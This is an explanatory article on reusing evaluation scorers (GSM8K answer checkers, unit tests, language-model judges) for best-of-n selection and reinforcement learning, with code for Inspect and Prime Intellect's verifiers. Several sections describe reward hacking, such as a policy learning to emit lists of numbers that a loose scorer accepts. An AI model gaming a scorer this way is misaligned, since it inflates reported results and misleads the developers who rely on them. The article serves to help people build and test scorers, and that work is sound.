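# Reusing evaluation scorers to select answers and train language models

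## What is an evaluation scorer, and what else can it be used for?

A benchmark for language models consists of tasks and a scorer, which rates each answer a model gives. The scorer can be a comparison of two strings, a set of tests that a program must pass, or a second language model with instructions for judging. Researchers build scorers to measure models, but a scorer can also pick the best of several answers to a question or supply the signal for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

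### A scorer for arithmetic

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), includes a problem about a baker called Beth. She makes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? The reference answer is 6. Suppose a model replies that 4 × 2 is 8 dozen, which makes 96 cookies, and that 96 / 16 = 6. A scorer for this benchmark needs only a few lines of Python:

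```
def score(reply, reference):
    numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+(?:\.\d+)?", reply)
    return 1 if numbers and float(numbers[-1]) == float(reference) else 0
```

The function returns 1 if the last number in the reply equals the reference and 0 otherwise.

Averaging these scores over GSM8K's thousand or so test problems gives the model's accuracy, which is a metric, a figure computed from many scores. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) describes an evaluation as selecting items, scoring each one and aggregating the results. Ordinary accuracy is the case where every score is 0 or 1 and the aggregate is their mean over the whole benchmark. Answer selection and training mostly skip the aggregation and use individual scores, so an error in scoring one reply affects them directly instead of being averaged with many other scores.

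To select an answer, a program samples several replies to Beth's problem and returns the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling, and a scorer that accepts or rejects answers in this way is called a verifier. The function above needs the reference answer, and someone who already has that answer doesn't need to choose among replies. The function is still useful for picking out good replies to train on, but helping a user with a new problem requires a scorer that works without a reference answer, such as tests written in advance or a model that estimates whether a solution is right.

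A scorer that compares replies with known answers can be used in training, because the developer has the answers to the training problems. In this setting, the model is called a policy: a probability distribution over possible replies. One complete attempt at a problem is a rollout, and its score is the reward, the number that the training algorithm is designed to increase. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, used GSM8K in almost exactly this way. It took the GSM8K training problems, added the standard evaluation prompt, extracted the final number from each reply and compared it with the label. The reward was 10 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. For MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it followed the evaluation's answer-matching logic.

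Software documentation now treats this double use as normal. According to NVIDIA's *Environments*, a page about its training library NeMo Gym, a verifier's scores serve as metrics in evaluation and as the reward signal in training. NVIDIA lists "scorer" and "grader" as other names for the verifier, while Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents uses "grader" and calls each attempt a "trial".

### Errors, and what counts as one

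The three lines of code sometimes give the wrong score. If a reply solves Beth's problem correctly but ends by adding that a family of four would eat 24, the last number is 24, so the score is 0. A reply of "half a dozen" also gets a 0, as does "1,000" where the reference is 1000, because the code splits the number at the comma. These are false negatives, correct answers that the scorer rejects. The scorer can also produce false positives, which are wrong answers that it accepts. For example, "somewhere between 4 and 6" gets a 1, although it doesn't answer the question.

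Suppose the model produces 100 replies across the benchmark, and careful reading by a person shows that 60 are correct.

| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 correct replies | 54 | 6 (false negatives) |
| 40 wrong replies | 2 (false positives) | 38 |

The scorer accepts 90% of the correct replies and 5% of the wrong ones. The difference, 0.85, is its Youden index, or J. A perfect scorer has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a scorer with negative J accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. J also tells how far the errors distort the metric:

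measured accuracy = 0.05 + 0.85 × true accuracy

The scorer measures this model's accuracy as 56%, when its true accuracy is 60%. A better model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 73%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17, but the better model still scores higher, as long as the scorer has the same error rates on both. That is usually good enough for comparing models.

All of this assumes that we know what a correct reply is. A model could reach Beth's answer by adding the first two numbers in the question, 4 + 2 = 6, and the scorer would return 1. This is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if only the final answer matters. Better number extraction would not prevent it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish the reward that the designer intends from the reward that the verifier emits, and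 note that the intended reward is itself a choice. Giving correct replies is also different from having the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a valid benchmark should predict a model's behaviour beyond the benchmark.

### Kinds of scorer

Gupta and Joshi group scorers by what they compare a reply with. An answer checker, like the one above, extracts the final answer, standardizes its format and tests whether it equals a reference answer, using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Most of these checkers' errors are rejections of correct answers, as when a string comparison rejects "0.5" because the reference is "1/2".

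Execution-based scorers run the reply. If Beth's problem asked for a program that computes each person's share, the scorer would run the program on some inputs and compare the outputs with known results. This works however the program is written, but it checks only the cases in the tests. If Beth's cookies are the only test, a program that always returns 6 passes. Gupta and Joshi found that test suites err more often by accepting wrong programs than by rejecting correct ones. They also count proof checkers as execution-based scorers. The checker for Lean, a language for formal proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

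A language-model judge reads the question and the reply, usually with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. It can recognise that "half a dozen" means 6, and it can score essays or medical advice, which string matching cannot do. It tends to err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, on 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By the formula above, J is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. But the type of scorer does not determine the direction of its errors. Rules can accept a lot of bad work if they check only a stand-in for the real goal, and badly written tests can reject good programs.

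### From averaging to searching

Suppose a programmer tries to reduce the false negatives by loosening the arithmetic scorer to accept any reply that contains the reference number. The reply about the family of four now passes, but a reply that lists every whole number from 1 to 1,000 also passes on nearly every problem in the benchmark.

If one reply in a thousand takes this form, the error adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to the model's measured accuracy, which is too little to notice. But if the scorer is used to select from 1,000 replies to a problem the model cannot solve, the chance that at least one of them is a list is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If one is, and no other reply happens to contain the reference number, best-of-n returns the list. In training, the list is the only rollout that earns a reward on that problem, so the update makes lists more likely. The next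 batch then contains more of them, and they earn rewards on easy problems too. The same flaw has more effect in selection and training because both favor the replies that trigger it, whereas an average counts those replies only as often as the model produces them.

This is why the error rate alone is weak evidence of whether a scorer is safe to reuse. If a scorer flips 5% of its verdicts at random, no way of writing will reliably earn false positives. The error triggered by the list of numbers is systematic, because it depends on a property of the reply that a policy can learn. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This condition is needed because training can't reinforce a list that the model never writes.

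Selection alone can produce the effect. Cobbe and colleagues used a trained verifier to choose among solutions from a model with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a wider search eventually finds and which outweigh the benefit of having more candidates.

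### A short history

Machine translation researchers faced this problem two decades ago. Their standard metric was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a system's output also occur in human translations of the same text. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced what became the usual method for tuning a system directly to such a metric. Translation systems then ranked candidate sentences by a weighted sum of features, and the method searched for the weights whose top-ranked candidates scored best on the metric. It had to try different weights along one direction at a time, because the metric changes only when a different candidate moves to the top.

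In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tested how training on a metric affects translations. One risk they listed was "systematic exploitation" of the metric by the training algorithm. They expected that without BLEU's penalty for brevity, training would favour absurdly short output. They trained systems on many different metrics, scored each system on all the others and asked people to judge a selection. Translation Edit Rate, which counts the edits that turn a translation into a reference, agrees with human judgement of ordinary output better than BLEU does, but people tended to prefer the output of systems trained on BLEU. From Chinese to English, training on edit rate instead of BLEU improved the edit rate from 76.8 to 71.3 (lower is better) but reduced the score on METEOR, another metric, from 43.3 to 38.7. These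 systems had only 14 to 16 adjustable weights, which presumably left far less room for exploitation than a modern language model has.

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extended selection by a learned verifier to mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. The benchmark's answer check thus produced the training data for a scorer that needs no answer key. Because the check covered only final answers, the training data also labelled solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Choosing the best of 100 solutions with this verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

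Lambert and colleagues introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, in their Tülu 3 recipe of November 2024. They note that others had trained models this way a little earlier, by matching answers, but only on mathematics. Tülu 3 made RLVR one stage of a general recipe, with about 30,000 prompts from mathematics and from instructions that a program can check. The stage raised the GSM8K accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter model from 84.3% to 87.6% and did not change the 70-billion-parameter model's 93.5%. Some runs of the smaller model reached 89.4%, but these high-scoring runs tended to do worse on other benchmarks, and Lambert and colleagues released a different version.

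RLVR spread after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes first training a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with others on the same problem. Fixed rules checked mathematics answers against known answers and code against test cases, and the reward gave equal weight to correctness and to putting the reasoning between the right tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models, which are learned scorers, for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the score rose without an improvement in the quality it was meant to measure.

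In September 2025, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. The method has since spread to medicine, science and open-ended writing. These fields often have no final number to extract, so developers rely on written criteria and language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi warn that the criteria can be wrong even when the judge applies them correctly.

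## How do evaluation and training frameworks represent a scorer?

The arithmetic scorer for Beth's cookies takes two strings and returns 1 or 0. Software that uses it also has to store the problems, run the model and handle each score. An evaluation framework turns the scores into metrics and logs for people to read, while a training framework passes one number per rollout to an optimiser. Both can use the same comparison code. Most of the difficulty in moving a scorer from one to the other comes from the code around it.

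### Evaluation frameworks

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An Inspect task consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds samples, and each sample has an input, such as the question about Beth, and a target, the reference answer. The solver produces the model's answer, either with a single call or by running an agent with tools. The scorer then receives the outcome and the target and returns a `Score`. Here is the arithmetic scorer in this form:

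```
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def last_number():
    async def grade(state, target):
        reply = state.output.completion
        found = re.findall(r"-?\d+(?:\.\d+)?", reply)
        last = found[-1] if found else None
        matches = last is not None and float(last) == float(target.text)
        return Score(value=CORRECT if matches else INCORRECT, answer=last)
    return grade
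```

UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* has a similar example that accepts answers within 1% of the target. Besides the value, a `Score` can hold the extracted answer, an explanation, a reason for the outcome and other metadata. UK AISI advises recording the extracted answer whenever there is one. For example, when the reply about the family of four gets a 0, a reader can see from the log that the scorer caused the mistake by extracting 24.

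The first line of the code names the metrics, here accuracy and its standard error. Before computing them, Inspect applies a reducer, which combines the scores from repeated attempts at one problem. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists reducers that take the mean (the default), the most common value or the maximum, and one that estimates pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The default reducer runs even on a single attempt, and it converts "C" (correct) to 1, "I" (incorrect) to 0 and "P" (partly correct) to 0.5. A string it doesn't recognize becomes 0, so a scorer that returns "pass" and "fail" gives every model an accuracy of zero unless its author supplies a converter.

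lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source library of benchmarks that the research group EleutherAI maintains, divides the work differently. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics*, a filter first extracts the answer from the reply. A scoring step compares it with the reference, a reduction combines repeated attempts, and an aggregation computes the metric. Authors usually choose these pieces in a configuration file instead of writing a function. They can also apply several filters to the same replies and report a metric for each.

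To reuse one of these benchmarks for training, a developer needs the filter as well as the metric. On its own, `exact_match` would compare several lines of reasoning about cookies with "6" and return 0. Multiple-choice benchmarks need a larger change. By default, lm-evaluation-harness scores them from the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, so the model never writes a reply that training could reward. A trainer could instead use the harness's scorer that extracts a letter from a written reply.

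OpenAI designed one grader format for both evaluation and fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a grader as a structured text object that can compare strings, measure text similarity, run a Python function or prompt another model to judge. Placeholders in the object stand for the dataset row and the model's output, and the framework fills them in the same way for evaluations and fine-tuning jobs. The reinforcement fine-tuning service used the grade as the reward. A few features were available for only one of the two uses. For example, developers could combine several graders with a formula only in reinforcement fine-tuning, and could measure similarity between text embeddings only in evaluations.

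OpenAI is now retiring both uses. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a November 2026 version of the same notice.

| Date | Graders in evaluations | Graders in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| June 3, 2026 | OpenAI announced the deprecation | |
| July 2, 2026 | | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer create jobs |
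| October 31, 2026 | Existing evaluations became read-only | |
| November 30, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the dashboard, the API and the graders | |
| January 6, 2027 | | Remaining customers can no longer create jobs |

OpenAI recommends that evaluation users move to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have effectively ended before January. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model available for it, and OpenAI had set o4-mini's shutdown for October 23, 2026.

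### Training libraries

The company Prime Intellect maintains verifiers, an open-source library for building environments. An environment packages tasks, a way for the model to act on them and a scorer. In the library's original interface, v0, these were a dataset, a harness and a rubric. A v0 rubric is a list of reward functions, each of which returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The reward for a rollout is the weighted sum of these numbers. According to Prime Intellect's v0 guide, a function with a weight of zero is logged but does not affect the reward.

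During training, a program called the orchestrator picks problems from the dataset, has the model attempt them, scores the rollouts with the rubric and sends them to the trainer, which updates the model with GRPO. An evaluation runs the same environment but stops after scoring. Prime Intellect writes that "RL environments and agent evals are the same abstraction". One risk of treating them as the same is that an evaluation may reuse the training problems, which v0 does by default if the developer provides no separate evaluation dataset. The resulting accuracy then partly measures how well the model has learned those particular problems.

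The company released a preview of a rewritten interface, v1, in July 2026. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* explains that developers increasingly want to run the same tasks with different coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, which bring their own tools and their own ways of shortening a long conversation. The new version therefore splits an environment into a taskset (the problems, tools and scoring), a harness (the program that runs the model) and a runtime (the computer or container where that program runs). The scoring code belongs to the task, so it stays the same when the harness changes. The arithmetic scorer now looks like this:

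```
class ProblemData(vf.TaskData):
    answer: float

class Problem(vf.Task[ProblemData]):
    @vf.reward
    async def last_number(self, trace: vf.Trace) -> float:
        numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+(?:\.\d+)?", trace.last_reply)
        return float(bool(numbers) and float(numbers[-1]) == self.data.answer)
```

The function uses the same regular expression and comparison as the Inspect version. It returns only a number, with no field for the extracted answer or an explanation, but the trace keeps the full conversation, rewards, metrics and errors. Prime Intellect notes that a developer can also pair a taskset with a reusable procedure such as best-of-n. The same scoring function can therefore be used for evaluation, selection and training.

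Prime Intellect has stopped maintaining v0 and plans to remove it. The new interface, v1, is still changing. In *byo harness*, Prime Intellect's guide to an earlier preview of v1, scoring functions take a task and a state instead of a trace. *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026), the release page for the November 2026 version, still labels the library as beta.

Copying the documentation's short examples can easily put a weak scorer into an environment. The first scorer in the v0 guide accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, so the list of whole numbers from the previous section would pass. Inspect's built-in `includes()` scorer follows the same rule. The addition example in Prime Intellect's *Tasksets*, part of the v1 documentation, is too strict. It requires the whole reply to equal the reference, so "The answer is 6" gets a 0. These rules are fine for demonstrations, but using them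 in a training run would be a mistake.

NVIDIA's NeMo Gym divides an environment into a dataset, an agent harness, a verifier and state, such as the files and databases the agent changes as it works. The verifier's scores can become metrics or rewards, and NVIDIA also describes using them to improve the harness by rewriting prompts or changing tools until the scores go up. This also optimizes against the scorer, so it can produce prompts that exploit the scorer's errors even though the model's weights stay fixed.

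NeMo Gym accepts tasks in two formats. For mathematics or simple tool use, each task can be one row of data, scored by a shared Python function called `verify()`. For tasks that need their own software, each task is a folder with instructions, an environment and tests. This folder format comes from Harbor, a framework for agent tasks that the verifiers library also supports. Prime Intellect imported Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, into verifiers with only a few lines of code. It didn't need a reward function because the task inherits Harbor's scoring. This makes reuse easy, but it also lets developers train on a benchmark without reading its tests.

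### Bridges between the two

Some packages connect a training library to an evaluation framework. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI* describes one for OpenEnv, an open-source library of environments. A developer trains a model in an OpenEnv environment and uses Inspect to test it before and after training on tasks that were not part of training. The Inspect scorer can either read the environment's own reward or compare the final result with a separate reference. Reading the environment's reward shows whether training raised it on new tasks. But this method repeats any mistakes in that reward, so it cannot reveal an exploit that also works on the new tasks.

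The inspect-openreward package lets Inspect run environments hosted by the OpenReward service. According to PyPI's *inspect-openreward* page, the solver opens a session with the service, gives the model the environment's tools and saves the final reward. The Inspect scorer only reads that reward. The verifiers library also has early support for environments from NeMo Gym and OpenEnv, so a single scorer may pass through several frameworks, each with its own defaults.

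### What does not carry over unchanged

BLEU, the translation metric from the previous section, is a corpus-level metric in lm-evaluation-harness. It adds up the matching word sequences over the whole test set before dividing. Suppose one translation matches the reference in 2 of its 4 words and another in 9 of its 10. The pooled result is 11 of 14 words, or 79%, while the average of the two separate results is 70%. Och's method could tune a system on the pooled figure because it compared settings of the whole system. GRPO compares individual replies, so it requires a score for each. A developer can compute BLEU for single replies, as OpenAI's text-similarity grader does, but the average of those scores is a different metric from the benchmark's.

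The reverse problem occurs with rewards that depend on a group of rollouts. An example in Prime Intellect's v0 guide adds 0.2 to a reply's reward if no other rollout on the same problem repeats it. If an evaluation runs each problem once, every reply is unique and gets the bonus, so the average reward doesn't measure diversity.

Categories and multiple scores have to be converted to a single number for training. An Inspect scorer can label a reply with a category, and a metric can then report how often each category occurs. A scorer can also return several values at once. An example in UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* rates a reply as correct or not and as concise or not, and computes a separate average for each. To train on both ratings, someone has to decide how much concision counts relative to correctness.

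Such weights can have unexpected effects. One example in the v0 guide gives a weight of 1 to the share of required keywords in a reply and 0.1 to a length score, which is 1 for replies under 500 characters and 0.5 otherwise. Staying under the limit therefore adds 0.05 to the reward. If a task has 4 keywords, each adds 0.25, so dropping one to stay short lowers the reward. If it has 25, each adds 0.04, so dropping one to get under the limit raises the reward. An evaluation that reports the two scores separately does not create this incentive.

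Many scorers for agents need more than the text of a reply. An Inspect scorer can read files or run commands in the sandbox, the isolated container where the agent worked. In NeMo Gym, tasks come with information meant only for the scorer, such as tests, which the verifier can run in the agent's sandbox or in a fresh one. OpenAI's Python graders receive only the model's output and the dataset row. They run without network access and are limited to 2 gigabytes of memory and two minutes. This is enough for Beth's problem, but not for a test suite that needs the repository the agent edited. Anyone who moves such a scorer must also keep its files where the model cannot read or change them.

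A language-model judge can cost much more in training than in evaluation because it is called more often. An evaluation on 1,000 problems needs 1,000 judge calls, while a training run of 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, needs 256,000. Prime Intellect also warns that in v0, an operation that blocks the program for 10 milliseconds adds up to 20 seconds of waiting when 2,000 rollouts run at once. It notes that the timeout in its evaluation command limits only generation time, so a scorer that might hang needs its own limit.

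Inspect can reduce judge calls with what UK AISI calls a cascade, which runs an exact match first and calls the judge only if the match fails. This saves money only on replies that pass the exact match. If a model gets 5% of problems right and the exact match produces no false positives, at least 95% of replies still go to the judge. A cascade also keeps every false positive from the exact match, since those replies never reach the judge.

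A judge model can also be shut down. OpenAI's graders can use nine models as judges, and OpenAI has set a shutdown date for each, the last on January 14, 2027. Replacing the judge changes the scorer, so a difference between old and new scores may come from the change of judge rather than the model being tested.

Rules about answer format cause perhaps the most ordinary failures. One filter in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation matches "The answer is" followed directly by digits. If the training prompt asks for the answer in a LaTeX box, the format used by the mathematics rubric in verifiers v0, this filter finds no match and every correct reply gets a 0. It also misses "The answer is $6" because of the dollar sign. Lambert and colleagues avoided a mismatch on GSM8K by using the standard evaluation prompt in training, but some of the gain on the benchmark may therefore come from learning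 its format.

### When grading fails

A scorer can fail to produce a score because a judge returns text without a verdict, a container crashes or a reference answer is missing. How the framework handles the missing score changes the metric and can change which model looks better.

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out three outcomes. If the scorer reaches a verdict, the sample counts in the metric. If scoring crashes, Inspect records an error and no score. If the scorer runs normally but cannot obtain a verdict, it returns an unscored result, which Inspect stores as NaN ("not a number") and leaves out of the metric.

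The policy depends on what failed. When the model under test ignores the required format, refuses or writes nothing, the sample counts as incorrect or unanswered, both of which score 0. When the judge's reply contains no readable grade, the sample goes unscored because the judge failed, not the model. A bug in the code or an unusable reference answer raises an error. Inspect can attach a label such as `invalid_response_format` or `grader_failed` so researchers can later count each kind of failure.

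UK AISI illustrates the policy with four samples. The model gets the first right and the second wrong, scoring crashes on the third, and the judge returns an unreadable verdict on the fourth. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it counts only the first two samples. If both scoring failures counted as 0, the accuracy would be 1/4. The true accuracy could be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, since the last two replies might be right or wrong.

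This result assumes that the run continues after the crash. By default, Inspect stops at the first error, so the user has to allow it to continue. With another setting, `score_on_error`, if a sample fails while the model is still working, Inspect scores what the model had done by then. If the third sample had failed this way and its partial work was wrong, it would count as incorrect and the accuracy would be 1/3. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect also records the error, and applies the setting only after using up any retries.

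Leaving failures out is not always more accurate than counting them as 0. Take 100 replies, of which 60 are correct, and a judge that fails on 10 of them but makes no other mistakes:

| The judge fails on | Accuracy with failures left out | Accuracy with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 correct and 4 wrong replies | 54/90 = 60% | 54% |
| 10 wrong replies | 60/90 = 67% | 60% |
| 10 correct replies | 50/90 = 56% | 50% |

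Leaving out replies the judge failed to score gives the true accuracy of 60% when the failures are unrelated to correctness. If the judge fails only on wrong replies, perhaps because they are long and confused, counting them as 0 is right and leaving them out overstates the model's accuracy. This matters when comparing models, since one that writes longer or stranger replies may cause more failures. Retries can also overstate accuracy. When Inspect retries a sample after an error, it can have the model generate a new reply, so a better reply may replace one that crashed the scorer.

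The number of failures is therefore worth reporting next to the accuracy. Inspect records how many samples it scored and how many went unscored, but these counts can omit failures. In the example with four samples, the counts are 2 and 1 because Inspect records the crash separately. Failures can also go uncounted when a problem is attempted more than once. If one attempt is correct and another goes unscored, the default reducer gives the problem a 1 and counts it as fully scored.

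OpenAI's graders use a simpler rule. A Python grader that crashes or returns an invalid number gives a 0, and so does a judge that returns something other than a number. A developer can't tell these failures from a wrong answer by the reward alone. However, OpenAI's technical reference shows that the company's tool for testing graders returns separate flags for a judge's refusal, an unreadable verdict and a crash in the Python code. The OpenReward bridge also gives a 0 to any sample that ends without a reward, which is reasonable when the model ran out of turns but less so if the session ended early for some other reason.

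In verifiers, much depends on how the scorer is written. According to Prime Intellect, the reward field can be empty after scoring in v0, and a separate field can hold an error. But the judge example in the v1 documentation checks only whether the judge's reply contains "yes". A refusal or an empty reply scores 0, just like a "no", and so does "Yes", because the check is case-sensitive. Another v1 example converts the model's whole reply to a number so that it can accept answers within a tolerance. If the reply contains any words, Python raises an exception. Inspect would treat this as the model's formatting mistake, but here it looks like a crash in the scorer.

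A developer who moves an Inspect scorer into a training library has to decide how to handle an unscored result. If the scorer returns NaN, the average reward for all rollouts on that problem also becomes NaN, unless the trainer filters it out first. If it returns 0 because the judge failed, training may push the model away from a correct reply. Dropping the rollout avoids both problems if the trainer can handle a group with one rollout missing.

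## How much does best-of-n selection gain from a scorer?

Best-of-n selection samples n answers from a model and returns the one that a scorer rates highest, without changing the model. If the scorer only accepts or rejects answers, selection returns a random accepted answer, or nothing if there are none. Selection helps only if at least one of the n answers is correct and the scorer can pick it out.

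### The upper bound

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves Beth's problem 30% of the time has a pass@4 of 76% and a pass@16 of 99.7%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a model's average accuracy in it gives too high a figure. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for the model, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Using each problem's own solve rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

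An error-free scorer with the reference answers reaches pass@n exactly, because it picks a correct answer whenever the samples include one. New questions come without reference answers, so pass@n is an upper bound on what selection can deliver. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) likewise describes coverage, another name for pass@k, as what a model could reach with a verifier that most deployments lack. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH reaches 98%, but Iyengar reports that majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no reference, stays near 43%.

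Some scorers do work on new questions. A proof checker needs only the formal statement and accepts only valid proofs, so selection in formal mathematics can reach pass@n. Unit tests need no reference program, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that human-written tests are rarely available in deployment, so a coding assistant would have to rely on automatically generated ones. Learned selectors, such as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, need neither tests nor a formal statement.

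### When an evaluation lets the model retry

Inspect, the evaluation framework from the previous section, can use a benchmark's own scorer for selection during the evaluation. Its `react()` agent calls tools in a loop until the model submits an answer. The model gets one attempt by default, but a developer can allow more:

```
react(tools=[bash(), text_editor()], attempts=3)
```

According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, Inspect runs the task's main scorer on each submission and counts a score of 1.0 as correct. If a submission is incorrect, the model can keep working and try again.

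Reported accuracy depends on how many times a model can retry after the scorer rejects its answer. A model that knows nothing about the subject and guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions would score 25% with one attempt. If it rules out each option the scorer rejects, it would score 75% with three attempts and 100% with four. On open-ended tasks, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would reach 66% with three independent attempts. The real figure could be higher, because the model can learn from its failed submissions, or lower, because it may repeat the same mistake.

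UK AISI argues that allowing multiple attempts is a good model of some kinds of work, such as an engineer trying several fixes for a bug while tests report success or failure. That is reasonable when a real user would have the tests too, but much less so when the scorer compares submissions with a hidden reference answer, since no user could give the model that feedback. In either case, readers need to know how many attempts were allowed before they can compare the result with others.

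A developer can also give the agent a best-of-n function that uses a separate model to choose one of several responses. The benchmark's scorer then grades only the final submission, so the measured accuracy is that of a system that could work on new questions.

### The ceiling for an imperfect scorer

Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers to a problem is correct, and the scorer accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Correct, accepted answers then make up pt of the total, and wrong, accepted answers make up (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

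pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 79% for a problem with p = 0.3, but only 15.5% for a harder one with p = 0.02. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that the scorer accepts something, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct. Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a correct answer is the product of the two probabilities:

success = pt/s × (1 − (1 − s)^n), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

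| Samples | p = 0.3, perfect scorer | p = 0.3, this scorer | p = 0.02, perfect scorer | p = 0.02, this scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 27.6% | 13.4% |
| 64 | 100% | 79% | 72.6% | 15.5% |

On the hard problem with 16 samples, this scorer selects a correct answer about half as often as a perfect one. It also returns a wrong answer 73% of the time, while a perfect scorer would return nothing rather than a wrong answer. The calculation assumes that attempts at a problem are independent and that the scorer has the same error rates on each. If the model keeps producing the same wrong answer and the scorer accepts it, more samples help even less than the table shows.

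The ceiling depends on the ratio t/f, whereas the Youden index from the first section is the difference t − f, so the better scorer for measuring accuracy can be the worse one for selection. A stricter scorer that accepts half of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones has a J of 0.49 instead of 0.80. On the hard problem, however, its ceiling is 50.5%, and with 64 samples it returns a correct answer 36% of the time instead of 15.5%. Rejecting a correct answer means drawing some extra samples, which is a much smaller problem than returning a wrong answer.

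A language-model judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, so running the scorer several times on each answer and taking a majority vote helps less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, a majority of three calls would raise t to 0.972, lower f to 0.028 and lift the ceiling on the hard problem from 15.5% to 41%. Different judges also tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Voting lowers the ceiling if it multiplies f by more than it multiplies t, which happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

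### Weak models and hard problems

The formula implies that a weak model gains less from the same scorer, because its p is lower. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and then checked the accepted programs against the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For most models they sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

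Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. An accepted solution converted decimals to whole numbers, an error the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. For several weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, so they could not match GPT-4o with this verifier even with unlimited samples.

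Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, rises with the model's ability. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above, because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model has p = 0.3 (30% of its programs are correct) and f = 0.1, 81% of its accepted programs are correct. For a strong model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the share is 97%.

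Within a benchmark, false positives are more common on hard problems. Suppose half of the problems have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.02, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 as before, and the program stops at the first accepted answer. Answers accepted on the first attempt are correct 88% of the time, compared with 34% on the third attempt and about 16% on the tenth, because nearly all the problems still without an accepted answer by then are hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern after human experts rechecked accepted answers, which were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts. This is a particular concern when developers use best-of-n to collect training examples for difficult problems.

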